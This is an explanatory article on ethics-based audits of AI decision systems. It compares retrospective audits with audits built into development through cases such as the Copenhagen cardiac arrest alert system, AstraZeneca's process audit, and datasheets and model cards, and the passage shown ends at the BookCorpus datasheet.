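# Ethics-Based Audits of AI Systems: Retrospective Audits and Audits Built into Development

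## What an ethics-based audit is and why its timing matters

An ethics-based audit is a structured check of whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, behaves in line with stated ethical principles. Hospitals, employers, lenders and public agencies use AI systems to make or inform decisions such as who receives extra care, whose job application a recruiter reads, and who gets a loan. Companies, governments and universities have published principles for the use of AI, and most of their lists include some version of fairness, transparency, avoidance of harm and respect for human autonomy. Publishing principles changes little by itself, and an audit is a way to find out whether anyone followed them.

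In a built-in audit, the organisation plans the checks before development starts and carries them out at set points along the way. A retrospective audit starts after the important design decisions, when the system is partly built, finished or already in use. The timing affects what an auditor can see and what anyone can still change.

### The definition and its neighbours

*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) defines an ethics-based audit as a structured process for comparing an entity's present or past behaviour with relevant principles or norms. The entity can be a person, a unit of an organisation or a technical system. Timing matters under this definition because a system that exists only as a plan has no behaviour to compare. At that stage, an auditor can examine only what the team has done so far, including which aims it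 chose, whom it consulted and what it wrote down.

*Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024) contrasts this definition, which starts from principles, with one by Brown and colleagues, who start from an algorithm's negative impact on people's rights and interests and then look for the features that cause it. An auditor who starts from principles may miss a harm that no listed principle mentions, while one who starts from harms may overlook a broken promise that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

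*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, distinguishes ethics-based audits from related audits by the standard each one applies, which is the easiest way to tell them apart. A legal compliance audit checks a system against the law. New York City, for instance, bars employers from using AI in hiring and promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the previous year. A performance evaluation checks a system against a technical specification, such as an accuracy target. An ethics-based audit concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond its legal duties. To show how legal and ethical standards can differ, Mökander cites Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that scraped billions of images from social media without users' consent. He writes that it was unclear whether the company broke the law, but that it plainly violated what people expected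 of it. In practice the types of audit overlap, since a lawyer needs technical measurements to show discrimination and a system that does not work can hardly be ethical.

An impact assessment is harder to distinguish from an audit. Its writers describe a system, estimate its effects on people and weigh the benefits against the risks, often on behalf of the organisation that wants to use it. Mökander and colleagues found that existing frameworks for ethics-based audits converge on a procedure built around impact assessment. An audit adds criteria fixed in advance and an auditor outside the ordinary chain of command, but the word "audit" doesn't guarantee either. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that laws and policies may use it to mean a self-assessment or a rigorous independent review, so anyone commissioning an audit should ask which they will get.

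### From a principle to a baseline

An auditor cannot check a principle such as "be fair" directly. Before looking at any results, the auditor needs a baseline that consists of the principles and the checkable statements drawn from them.

In a well-known American case, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that predicted patients' health risks. Ratti and Graves (2025) recount in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* that the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Its designers had used health spending as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for health risk, but people with poor access to care spend less on it, however ill they are.

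Suppose an auditor has to check such a system for fairness. Buda, Guerreiro and colleagues (2022), in *Foundations for fairness in digital health apps*, set out a usable sequence. The assessor first establishes what the system is for, and whether it predicts the real target or a proxy that someone chose for convenience. Next comes a list of the groups in the population it covers, then a choice of the groups most at risk and a reference group to compare them with, and only then a metric. A natural metric here is the false negative rate: of the patients who truly need extra care, the share whom the system fails to flag. The checkable statement might then read: "Among seriously ill patients, the false negative rate for Black patients exceeds the rate for White patients by no more than five percentage points." If the system missed 70 of 200 seriously ill Black patients and 40 of 200 White ones,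 the rates would be 35% and 20%, and it would fail. (These numbers are invented, and a real auditor would have to defend the five points.)

A different baseline could reverse the audit's verdict. If the baseline had required only that the system predict spending equally well for both groups, the system might have passed, because it did look fair when measured against spending.

The choice of statement is therefore a moral decision, and the literature offers no neutral way to make it. Mökander and colleagues count more than six definitions of fairness, some of them mutually exclusive. They would let an organisation choose, provided it publicly states and justifies its choice. Ratti and Graves are less comfortable with that freedom because a team can pick the most convenient metric and skip the ethical reflection that the audit should prompt. The temptation to do so is probably stronger in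 a retrospective audit, where the system owner (the organisation responsible for building or using the system) may already know which definition its system would satisfy.

Error rates don't measure every part of fairness. The European Union's expert group on AI, whose principles Laine and colleagues use, counts people's ability to contest a decision and seek redress as part of fairness. An audit might therefore check the statement that every patient the system turns down can learn the reason and ask a clinician to reconsider. The auditor would check this by reading procedures and interviewing staff, and might not need to examine the model.

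### What auditors examine, and who they are

Work of that sort is a process audit, which examines how an organisation makes and records its decisions but does not test the system itself. In a system audit, the auditor examines the data, model, code or outputs of a particular system, for example by feeding it many inputs and comparing the results across groups. Mökander points out that outsiders can run these input-and-output tests without the company's approval. Such tests can reveal a gap between groups without explaining it. An auditor who studies the process may trace the gap to an unrepresentative dataset or an inadequate test, although a team with flawless procedures can still build a bad system. Mökander wants auditors to combine process and system audits.

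Internal auditors, unlike external ones, work for the system owner. According to Laine and colleagues, internal auditors can draw on information from inside the system, while external ones typically have only public information and the model's outputs, and may never see the training data. An external auditor hired by the owner can get more access, as when the drug company AstraZeneca contracted one in 2021, but then the organization being audited is paying the auditor. Mökander and colleagues insist that any auditor must operate independently of the people under review. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise rather than an audit. Diakopoulos adds that external auditors can take part before a system's release only if the owner invites them or the law requires it.

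### Which decisions are still open at each stage

The life of an AI system has six stages: purpose, data, model, testing, use and retirement. Teams don't always follow them in order. They go back for more data after a bad test and may retrain a system that is already in use. Still, the decisions they make at each stage become assumptions in later ones. Ratti and Graves imagine a company that delivers meals to patients with diabetes and wants an AI tool that uses health records to pick the patients who would benefit most. The table follows a similar tool and adds use and retirement to their example.

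| Stage | Decisions still open | What an auditor can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether to build the tool at all; what counts as a benefit; who qualifies | The team's aims, reasons and consultations |
| Data | Whether to include scanned records, which are full of gaps but may come from underserved areas; how to treat missing results | The datasets and the reasons for leaving people out |
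| Model | Which quantity to predict; which social and medical factors to keep | Code, design choices, first outputs |
| Testing | Which errors matter most; where to set the cut-off; whether to release | Results in controlled conditions |
| Use | Whether to adjust, retrain, restrict or withdraw the tool | Real decisions and their effects on patients |
| Retirement | Which records to keep; whether to revisit past decisions | Whatever record survives |

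A built-in audit begins in the top row and continues down the table. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) proposes a version in which auditors clarify the ethical expectations at the start and later compare the test results with them. A retrospective audit begins lower down, at any point from a half-built model to a system no longer in use. The auditor then has to reconstruct what happened in the upper rows from the documentation trail, the dated records of what the designers decided and why.

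A team can still revise earlier decisions when an audit starts late, but doing so takes more work. At the purpose stage, the team can replace spending with a measure of medical need by agreeing to do so and finding the data. Once the system is running, the same change requires the team to get new data, retrain the model, test it again and give staff new instructions, and patients have to wait while this happens.

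Many existing checks nevertheless fall in the lower half of the table. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) examined trust marks, which are quality labels for AI systems, in a catalogue kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It found that their criteria mostly apply once a model exists, during testing, validation and deployment. Planning and data collection received much less attention.

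### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

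Both halves of the dilemma have the same cause. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a young technology is still easy to change, but its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life, which also makes it hard to change. Collingridge called the result entrenchment, which Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, describe as a web of technologies that have come to depend on one another. The longer people wait for better evidence from a technology's use, the harder the technology becomes to change.

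An audit prevents harm only if the auditor finds the fault and the system owner can still afford to fix it. As a system moves from plan to daily use, faults generally become easier to find but harder to afford to fix, and any harm done in the meantime adds up. Auditing at every stage would reduce this trade-off, and *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) recommends a continuous process that feeds into redesign. But every round takes money and staff time, which may burden smaller companies most, and a team that changes its model may have to repeat checks it has already paid for.

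It is less clear how strongly the dilemma applies to a single AI system. Collingridge wrote about whole technologies, and Liebert and Schmidt remark that he is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. A hospital can retrain a risk model more easily than a country can rebuild its power grid, but retraining cannot make up for the care that patients have already missed.

Some foresight is also possible. Genus and Stirling note that knowledge about a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even before anyone knows how a new technology will work in operation. For example, since the Obermeyer study, anyone building a tool to predict patients' needs has had reason from the start to distrust spending as a proxy. Collingridge's own remedies included keeping options open and choosing technologies that people can correct later. An early auditor can check for these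 without forecasting, by asking whether the hospital could switch the tool off and whether staff could still do the job without it.

### Too late, or too early

Auditing has critics on both sides, who have so far relied more on argument than on measurement. Mökander wrote in 2023 that empirical research had not yet substantiated claims about auditing's limitations or its benefits.

Some critics complain that audits come too late to matter. Buda and colleagues hold that all algorithmic audits suffer from their "post-hoc nature", which does the most damage when a problem stems from a choice made at the start. In an earlier audit, some of them found that too much emphasis on limiting the collection of personal data, a privacy measure, can make bias harder to detect. Without records of age, gender or ethnicity, the auditors had to rely on indirect evidence. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0*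 (2023) similarly criticises external audits for yielding a judgement only after a system is on the market. Several practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described ethics reviews inside companies as optional "add-ons" near the end of the design cycle, with limited influence on the choice of data and model. Critics who object to late audits tend to favour ethics by design, which means building ethical aims into a system from the beginning.

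"All" is too strong, however. Buda and colleagues name the framework by Raji and colleagues as one of the audits they mean, yet *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide for researchers who work with language models, recommends that framework because teams can use it during development. The complaint is a strong objection to retrospective audits but hardly applies to those built into development.

Audits built into development face the complaint that an early reviewer judges a system nobody has yet used. *Ethics Whitepaper* observes that even simple AI tools may be used in complicated settings, and that their downstream effects are hard to foresee. Mökander and colleagues concede that auditors cannot ensure the compliance of systems "yet to emerge", and that tests in controlled settings support only limited conclusions about later performance. A team may also release a system that is rather different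 from the approved design.

In *Defining ethical standards for the application of digital tools*, Samuel and Derrick propose an ethics review of AI research in public health after the research is complete. They argue that many of the ethical worries concern what an algorithm does to society rather than how researchers made it. One of their cautionary cases is Google Flu Trends, an algorithm that predicted influenza outbreaks from people's web searches and missed the peak of the 2013 season in the United States. The review would take place after the algorithm is built but before anyone relies on it for decisions, much as regulators approve a drug before it goes on sale. At that point a committee can examine the data and demand further validation, but it has no record of what happens when doctors and health agencies act on the predictions.

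## Setting up and running a retrospective audit

Before gathering evidence about an existing system, an auditor has to settle which version to audit, which decisions the owner can still change, what the baseline is, who may see what, who is on the team, and what will happen to the findings. It helps to settle these in roughly that order because, for instance, an auditor cannot choose technical experts without knowing whether the owner will let anyone see the model.

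Much of the practical advice comes from two audits. In *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2021), Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues describe their assessment of a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects signs of cardiac arrest. They used Z-Inspection, a procedure that Zicari's group began developing in 2018. Mökander and Floridi watched the drug company AstraZeneca prepare for and go through an audit in 2021, and reported what they saw in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022).

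### Six things to settle first

A system in use may have gone through several versions, which are easy to confuse. An early version of the Copenhagen system raised false alarms because passing buses and scraping chairs sounded like the gasping breaths of someone in cardiac arrest. The owner and the software company then made the system ignore background noise and work only from the words. Yet the published assessment also states that the system has access to background noise, and it suggests that explanations of an alert might mention breath sounds. That advice may not fit the version in use. An auditor can avoid this confusion by writing down the model version, the dates of the training data, the cut-off for an alert and the instructions to staff, and asking the owner to confirm the list. If the owner updates the model during the audit, the auditor must either start again or label the report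 as covering the old version.

The auditor next lists the decisions behind that version and marks each as closed or open. A decision is closed when changing it is no longer practical or when its effects have already happened. In Copenhagen, the choice of training data was nearly closed, because changing it meant training a new model. The look of the alert, its cut-off and the rule for what a dispatcher does next were still open. The decision to use the system at all was also open, though an owner may prefer to leave it off the list. Closed decisions still deserve attention because they may explain a fault or give someone a claim to redress, but there is little point in recommending changes to them.

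The baseline should be final before the team starts discussing issues. *What a Philosopher Learned at an AI Ethics Evaluation* (Brusseau, 2020) describes a team that changed its principles partway through. The team was assessing a device that analyses heart rhythms for signs of coronary disease, and its members worried that cheap tests would increase demand for further tests and draw public money away from schools or parks. They first framed this worry in terms of beneficence, then switched to principles that gave beneficence no such role, so they had to rebuild the argument around justice. They later switched again, ending up with the ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group. A team can't tell which principles suit a system until it has tried them, so a short trial on two or three issues makes sense, as long as the list then stays fixed. AstraZeneca's auditors had less to decide because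 they judged the company against the five principles it had published in November 2020. The drawback is that an owner who writes the principles also limits which failings the auditors can identify.

Access and conflicts of interest are harder, because the people who built a system know the most about it and have the most to lose from a critical audit. In *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) review Z-Inspection assessments of five systems. Their policy is to keep any outside vendor off the team and have the owner declare its ties to the vendor. In some cases the vendor may communicate with the team only through the owner. They adopted these rules after assessing a system that was already on sale. The Copenhagen team had no direct contact with the vendor and signed no confidentiality agreement with it, so they never learned in detail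 how the model worked. Brusseau's team accepted such an agreement and got to handle the device, but Brusseau could describe it only in broad terms. Whatever the terms, the auditor should get them in writing, including which data, documents and people the team can reach and what it may publish. The report should state any access the owner refused.

Vetter and colleagues recommend a team of 10 to 20 people. Their model team has 15: a leader, a note-taker, two representatives of the system's owner, three experts in the field where the system is used, three technical experts, two ethicists, two lawyers and one representative of the users. It includes no affected people, although the same article lists them among the required roles and later gives them their own working group. Anyone copying this team should add them. Several specialists from one field can be useful, since a general practitioner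 and a dermatologist, for example, see different patients and want different things from a tool. Vetter and colleagues found that adding members partway through could unbalance the discussion, so they would do it only to fill a gap in knowledge. Brusseau found that 8 to 12 people worked well in an online meeting, which suggests that a team of 20 will do much of its work in smaller groups.

Finally, the agreement should record who asked for the audit, who receives the findings, who must reply and by when, and whether the auditors will come back. It should also limit what the owner may claim afterwards. Z-Inspection produces non-binding advice, and the group behind it doesn't certify systems. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) suggests that such an assessment can prepare an organisation for the administrative work of complying with the EU's AI Act, which is a much smaller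 claim than saying the organisation complies. Mökander warns in his 2023 doctoral thesis that if outsiders cannot verify what "audited" means, the word may do more harm than good by giving people a false sense of security.

### When the system is only partly built

A half-built system may have no fixed version to audit, only a prototype, some data and a plan that changes every week. The auditor should therefore audit a dated snapshot and put that date on every finding. The list of open decisions also needs a column for when each decision will be made. If the developers are going to pay for a dataset next month, the auditor should look at the dataset before the user interface.

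*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes work of this sort on a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic risk scores. Its developers used Z-Inspection to check their initial design decisions against the EU's framework. Developers have to take part because they will change the design, but working with them makes the auditor somewhat less independent. An auditor who helped choose the training data will find it hard to judge that choice impartially two years later, so the owner should plan to have someone else audit the finished system.

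The findings also take a different form. Nobody can say yet whether the finished system will miss more cases in one group than in another, but the auditor can turn that worry into a test the system must pass. Vetter and colleagues suggest using Z-Inspection this way during development. They also want each round to record what the team knows and doesn't know, so that the next round can start from that record. Sometimes the system's aim changes, as when a disagreement between experts led the owners of a tool for assessing skin lesions to refine its main goal.

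### Z-Inspection's three phases

Z-Inspection began when university computer scientists tried to assess a real system against the EU's guidelines. They could judge its technical properties but didn't know enough to judge its medical ones or the ethical implications of a technical fault, so they brought in other experts. The members are unpaid and take no money from the system's owners. They keep a log of their work through all three phases: set-up, assess and resolve.

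The set-up phase covers conflicts of interest, access and the team. The team also sets the boundaries of the assessment by deciding which people and institutions around the system to consider. In Copenhagen these included callers, dispatchers, ambulance crews, patients' families, the vendor and the health service. The team did not assess whether the system was legal.

The assess phase begins with usage scenarios, which describe who uses the system, what each person wants from it, and what happens step by step. The owner presents the system in workshops, and the team asks questions. In one Copenhagen scenario, a patient collapses and a bystander calls. The system listens while the dispatcher asks questions, then an alert appears and the dispatcher decides whether to act on it. The team can ask about each step, such as what the dispatcher should do if the alert seems wrong. Vetter and colleagues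 noticed that owners tended to control how a system's use was described, even when they had little experience of its wider effects. They therefore keep the owner's information separate from the team's own and ask the owner for precise claims, each with evidence.

It also helps to try the system. Brusseau's team already knew that the heart device reported a positive or negative result, but seeing it as a green or red light made them wonder what patients would do with it, such as whether those who saw green would start eating badly. They also wondered how much risk red meant. The company later added a yellow light for results in between, though Brusseau wasn't sure whether that made matters better or worse.

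The experts then describe the issues they see in their own words. Vetter and colleagues had the most success with working groups whose members shared a background, such as radiologists or machine learning specialists. Each group writes a preliminary report without consulting the others, so that one forceful person cannot sway everybody. After the groups have written their reports, the team maps the issues to the EU guidelines' seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The guidelines' four broader principles proved too coarse for this mapping, and their longer list of sub-requirements gave people too many options.

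One issue can fall under several requirements, and people with different backgrounds map the same issue differently. Vetter and colleagues regard this as a strength because it brings out different sides of a problem. But it also makes the number of issues under each requirement a poor measure of how a system performs.

The mapping nearly failed in the largest case. *Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19* covers a system that a hospital in Brescia, Italy, had been using experimentally since December 2020 to help radiologists judge lung damage. More than 40 experts took part and identified more than 50 issues. Different groups described the same problem in different jargon, and no one could keep all the issues in mind. Sorting them by requirement didn't help, because the groups had assigned similar issues to very different requirements. The team built a language-processing tool to find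 descriptions with similar meanings, and people from each group then agreed on the final list. A smaller team probably wouldn't have needed the tool.

Some issues are tensions between two things worth having, such as privacy and accuracy. The team uses a catalogue of common tensions, written by Whittlestone and colleagues for the Nuffield Foundation, to help members who have no training in ethics. It then sorts the tensions it finds into three kinds. A true dilemma is one that any system for the same task would face. A practical dilemma comes from features of the particular system, and more data, money or time may resolve it. In a false dilemma, some available option satisfies both sides. For example, a clinic may believe it must store patients' names to check its model's accuracy when coded records would do just as well.

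In the resolve phase, the team's recommendations depend on the type of dilemma. For a true dilemma, the team advises the owner to choose a trade-off and explain the choice openly. For a practical dilemma, it usually gives technical advice, such as collecting more data or validating the model again. For a false dilemma, it recommends the option that removes the conflict. Where necessary, the phase also includes monitoring the system over time, since new data or new habits among staff can undo an earlier good result.

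An audit team's discussions can go on too long. Brusseau recalls an online meeting that turned into an emotional argument about capital punishment after he brought up Kant's example of executing prisoners. In the end, each member had to put every issue on a short form with a description, a requirement and a tension, which lost some nuance but allowed the team to finish.

### The Copenhagen cardiac arrest system

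Dispatchers at Copenhagen's emergency medical services failed to recognise about a quarter of the cardiac arrests that happened outside hospital. In those cases nobody knew until the ambulance arrived, so the dispatcher could not talk the caller through resuscitation. According to figures Zicari and colleagues cite, the probability of survival falls by about ten percentage points with every minute without resuscitation. Dispatchers also get little practice, because cardiac arrests account for about 1% of calls and each of the roughly 65 dispatchers handles only 10 to 20 a year.

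A team led by Stig Nikolaj Blomberg of the emergency services had a start-up build a system to help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest. The company trained and tested it on recordings of emergency calls from 2014. One model turns speech into text, and a second searches the text for signs of cardiac arrest, such as a caller saying that the patient is unconscious and has blue lips. The system then alerts the dispatcher, who may ignore the alert. It went into use in autumn 2020.

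The assessors had two studies by the owner to work with. In the first, researchers ran the model on 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 were eligible cardiac arrest cases. The model recognised more of the arrests than the dispatchers did, and was faster, with a median time of 44 seconds compared with 54. But only 20.9% of its positive predictions were correct, compared with 33.0% of the dispatchers'. The second study was a randomised trial on 5,242 live calls. The model again recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers alone, but its alerts did not help dispatchers recognise significantly more of them. The owner published this result only after the system was in use.

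About 30 people assessed the system, with four working groups: ethics; law and healthcare; healthcare; and machine learning. They agreed on ten issues.

| Issue | EU requirement | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear whether dispatchers should follow an alert or merely consider it | Human agency and oversight | The owner's account of how dispatchers use the system |
| Protection of callers' and patients' data | Privacy and data governance | The owner's statement that it follows EU data protection law; few details on storage or anonymisation |
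| Consent to the trial | Human agency and oversight | Written consent from dispatchers only; the regional ethics committee waived approval |
| Unrepresentative training data | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | A Danish language model; reports in a workshop of more missed cases among callers with heavy dialects or no Danish |
| Harm from the system's errors | Technical robustness and safety | False positives in both studies; no data on survival |
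| No explanation of alerts | Transparency | An opaque, proprietary model; alerts without reasons |
| Vulnerability to cyberattack | Technical robustness and safety | No security test; an inference from the model's opacity |
| Doubtful benefit | Societal and environmental well-being | No significant improvement in the trial |
| Too little diversity among trial participants | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The design of the trial |
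| Unclear status as a medical device | Technical robustness and safety | The owner's statement that the system had no CE certification, which the EU requires for medical devices |

The evidence for these concerns varies in strength. A randomised trial supports the doubt about the system's benefit, but the concern about cyberattacks is untested. The evidence for the language problem falls between the two. It comes from a workshop report and is what one would expect of a model trained on Danish. The team also suspected a bias towards older men, but questioned whether it was a bias, since older men have the most cardiac arrests. An auditor would need to check whether the system misses a larger share of women's cardiac arrests than of men's, which older men's share of the training data cannot show.

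Zicari and colleagues published before they had verified the owner's claims or ranked the issues by urgency, and they called their five recommendations preliminary. They advised the owner to:

1. show dispatchers what prompted an alert;
2. rebalance the training data, or warn dispatchers when a call differs too much from it;
3. involve patients and callers in any redesign;
4. study how the dispatchers' questions affect the system's accuracy;
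5. ask the Danish authorities whether the system needed certification as a medical device.

The first recommendation is weakly supported because it assumes that the trial was disappointing because dispatchers didn't trust the alerts. Elsewhere in the article, distrust is only one of several hypotheses that the team still had to check. Dispatchers may have grown tired of false alarms, since fewer than one alert in five was correct, or the alert may have been too easy to overlook. An explanation would do little for someone who hadn't noticed the alert. The article is also inconsistent about the dispatchers' role in the design. It describes workshops in which they helped design the alert, but states elsewhere that they "were not involved in the system design". Perhaps they worked on the alert but not the model. It would have been worth asking them, because the team wondered whether dispatchers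 had chosen an alert that put too little pressure on them.

The classification of tensions is also open to question. The team found nine and classed eight as true dilemmas, one as practical and none as false. Under Z-Inspection's rules, the main advice for a true dilemma is to be open about the trade-off. This requires rather little of an owner, so an owner has good reason to prefer that label. One of the eight was the tension between accuracy and fairness to minorities, yet the second recommendation proposes better training data as a remedy. A problem that better data can reduce looks at least partly practical. An auditor should therefore ask for the reasoning behind each label.

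The conflict between accuracy and the dispatcher's autonomy is harder to resolve. Zicari and colleagues point out that if the system catches more cardiac arrests than dispatchers do, people could die when dispatchers overrule it. For the patient, it makes no difference whether a human or a machine made the mistake. But if dispatchers had to obey every alert, more than four times out of five they would send help to someone who was not in cardiac arrest, and other patients might wait longer for an ambulance. The team could not settle the question because the trial had not measured how many people survived.

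### AstraZeneca's process audit

AstraZeneca's auditors examined the organisation but did not test its AI systems. An outside firm carried out the audit in the last quarter of 2021, and the company's internal audit department coordinated it. The auditors reviewed how the company governed AI in general, then looked closely at selected projects, relying on interviews and sample documents. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, equivalent to roughly three and a half people working full time. Mökander and Floridi followed the company's preparations and the audit for 12 months, sitting in on meetings and interviewing 18 people. They disclose that AstraZeneca was funding Mökander's doctoral research at the time.

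Choosing projects to audit was difficult because the company had no inventory of its AI systems, and people disagreed about what counted as AI. The internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared new paperwork for methods they had used for years. "We are not doing any AI projects," said one manager, who described the work as large-scale analytics. The company settled on a list of examples. Its principles applied to an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not to an ordinary statistical test during data analysis. Managers could use the examples to work out whether the principles applied to their own projects, but nobody had a complete list of AI systems, so the auditors had to let the business identify and select the projects.

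Even if every selected project does well, auditors cannot assume the same of projects that nobody put forward. To include those projects, auditors could draw up a rough list of the organisation's AI projects from purchasing records and software licences, then choose some at random and others based on their risk.

The auditors also lacked information about systems bought from suppliers. One of AstraZeneca's principles concerned robust and inclusive datasets, so the auditors asked how project teams had collected and cleaned their data. But neither they nor the company's staff could fully see the training data for the bought systems or the suppliers' internal processes. One participant had asked an outside partner for the data and failed to get it. Mökander and Floridi worry that if strict rules apply only to in-house work, companies will send their riskiest projects elsewhere. They recommend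 including ethical criteria in procurement and in contracts with partners. By the time of a retrospective audit, it is too late to add these criteria unless the contract is up for renewal, and the auditor can only report which claims about the data nobody could check.

An audit without system tests can show whether a company has rules for AI, whether staff know them, and whether the chosen projects followed them. During AstraZeneca's audit, parts of the company were still unaware of the document that turned the principles into concrete requirements. Some of the benefit came before the auditors arrived, because the approaching audit gave managers a reason to discuss the principles with their teams. The auditors learned more from open questions and follow-ups than they would have from a checklist.

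However, they could not show how any system affected patients, a limit Mökander and Floridi acknowledge. One participant wondered what the discussion of assumptions and documentation had to do with AI. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a framework that adds checks of data, models and experimental results to the interviews. Even a process auditor with little time could ask one project for its test data and check the reported results against it.

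### Depending on the owner

Both audits could go only as far as the owner allowed. Vetter and colleagues describe cases in which the owner asked for the assessment, supplied the information and decided whether to follow the advice, and they acknowledge that an owner may have reasons to withhold facts or ignore the results. Zicari and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that organisations that volunteer are open to change. If so, the organisations that most need an audit are also the least likely to ask for one.

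A formally independent team can still have this problem. The Copenhagen article describes an independent team, but it also calls the work a self-assessment carried out jointly with the owner, and Blomberg, who led the project under assessment, co-wrote the article. The team couldn't have done without the owner's knowledge, but a more independent arrangement would let the owner correct factual errors and publish a reply, while leaving the conclusions to people with no stake in the system.

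Funding creates a similar difficulty. Z-Inspection's volunteers are financially independent of the system's owner, but too few qualified people have had time for code reviews, security reviews or deliberate attempts to make a system fail. AstraZeneca's auditors could spend 14 weeks on the audit, but the company they were auditing was paying them.

Evidence from outside sources helps more. In Copenhagen the owner's researchers identified missed cases using the Danish Cardiac Arrest Register, which ambulance staff fill in, so the count did not depend on what the dispatcher or the model had noticed. The owner also gave the assessors an anonymised dataset from the trial, and they reproduced the trial's main findings. This confirmed the calculations but not how the owner had collected the data. An auditor can look for outside sources, such as complaints, court cases or public registers, before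 asking the owner for anything.

Zicari and colleagues conclude that there should be some requirement that independent experts be able to assess a system before deployment. A regulator could impose this requirement, or a hospital or public agency could make access for auditors a condition of buying a system.

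## Reconstructing decisions from documents

A retrospective audit usually begins with documents. They are easier to gather than interviews, and a dated email can help an interviewer ask better questions. Documents from development were also written before anyone knew how the system would turn out, which everyone the auditor interviews now knows.

### Which records to ask for

The auditor should ask for original files, with their dates and earlier drafts, rather than rely on the system owner's summary. Eight kinds of record cover most of the decisions in a system's life.

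| Record | Ethical question it can help answer | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | Was the aim acceptable, and has the use drifted from it? | A date, a named owner, uses the team ruled out |
| Data sources and consent | Did people know about this use of their data and agree to it? | The exact wording people saw |
| Labelling instructions | What did the labellers count as "fraud", "need" or "risk"? | Signs that the label is a proxy |
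| Model versions | Which model produced the decision that someone disputes? | The dates each version went live |
| Test results | Did the owner know about unequal errors before release? | Results by group, and the version tested |
| Change log | How quickly did the owner act once it knew of a fault? | Long gaps after a known problem |
| Complaints | Whom has the system harmed, and could they get a decision changed? | Outcomes and waiting times |
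| Contracts | Who answers for a fault, and who may inspect the supplier's data? | Audit rights and confidentiality terms |

Statements of purpose are often too vague to check. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) includes a template that would make them more useful, with an owner, a creation date and the date of the last update. The template also has a space for uses the data is not intended for, with reasons, and another for the people consulted about their needs and how the writers resolved conflicts between those needs. If that last entry were filled in, an auditor would know whether anyone had asked the affected people, and what happened when they disagreed with the owner.

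The records are more useful when the auditor compares them. For example, a test report dated 10 May is less reassuring if the version history shows that the model went live on 2 May. It helps to build a single timeline from all eight kinds of record before reading any of them closely.

### Datasheets and model cards

Two standard documents bring some of this information together. A datasheet describes a dataset, and a model card describes a trained model.

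*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapts a practice from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. Its questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Many are specific enough for an auditor to use. Makers who answer them reproduce the exact wording of the notice they gave people, explain whether people could later withdraw consent, and state who collected the data and how much those collectors were paid.

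Gebru and colleagues want a dataset's creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, then answer each group of questions during the stage it concerns. They oppose automating the answers because answering is supposed to make the creators think, and perhaps change their plans. A datasheet written this way should have several edits spread over months. If all the answers date from one afternoon, the team probably treated it as paperwork. They also warn that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains, so an auditor with access to the data still has to inspect it.

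*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposes a record of one or two pages with nine sections. An auditor will get the most from the model's version and date, its out-of-scope uses, the cut-off for a decision, and the test results by group. The results should also cover combinations of groups, which the paper illustrates with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges found no discrimination against Black women because the company hired women and hired Black people, but the women it hired were White secretaries and the Black people it hired were men in factories. A model card that reports results for women and for Black applicants only separately could hide the same kind of discrimination.

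The section on training data is the weak part of the format. Mitchell and colleagues accept that this information "may not be possible to provide in practice" and ask for minimal details, such as how the data is distributed across groups. A developer can therefore follow the format and still leave an auditor with little idea of where the data came from.

### The BookCorpus datasheet

The makers of a dataset are supposed to write its datasheet. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) provides one for a dataset that other people had made years earlier. Documentation debt is the backlog that builds up when many people use a dataset that hardly anyone has described.

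BookCorpus is a collection of free ebooks from Smashwords, a self-publishing site. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assembled it to train a model that matched scenes in films with passages in books. By April 2021, developers had used it to help train more than thirty influential language models, including Google's BERT and early members of OpenAI's GPT series. Its makers had described it in a short paragraph and six summary statistics, including a count of 11,038 books.

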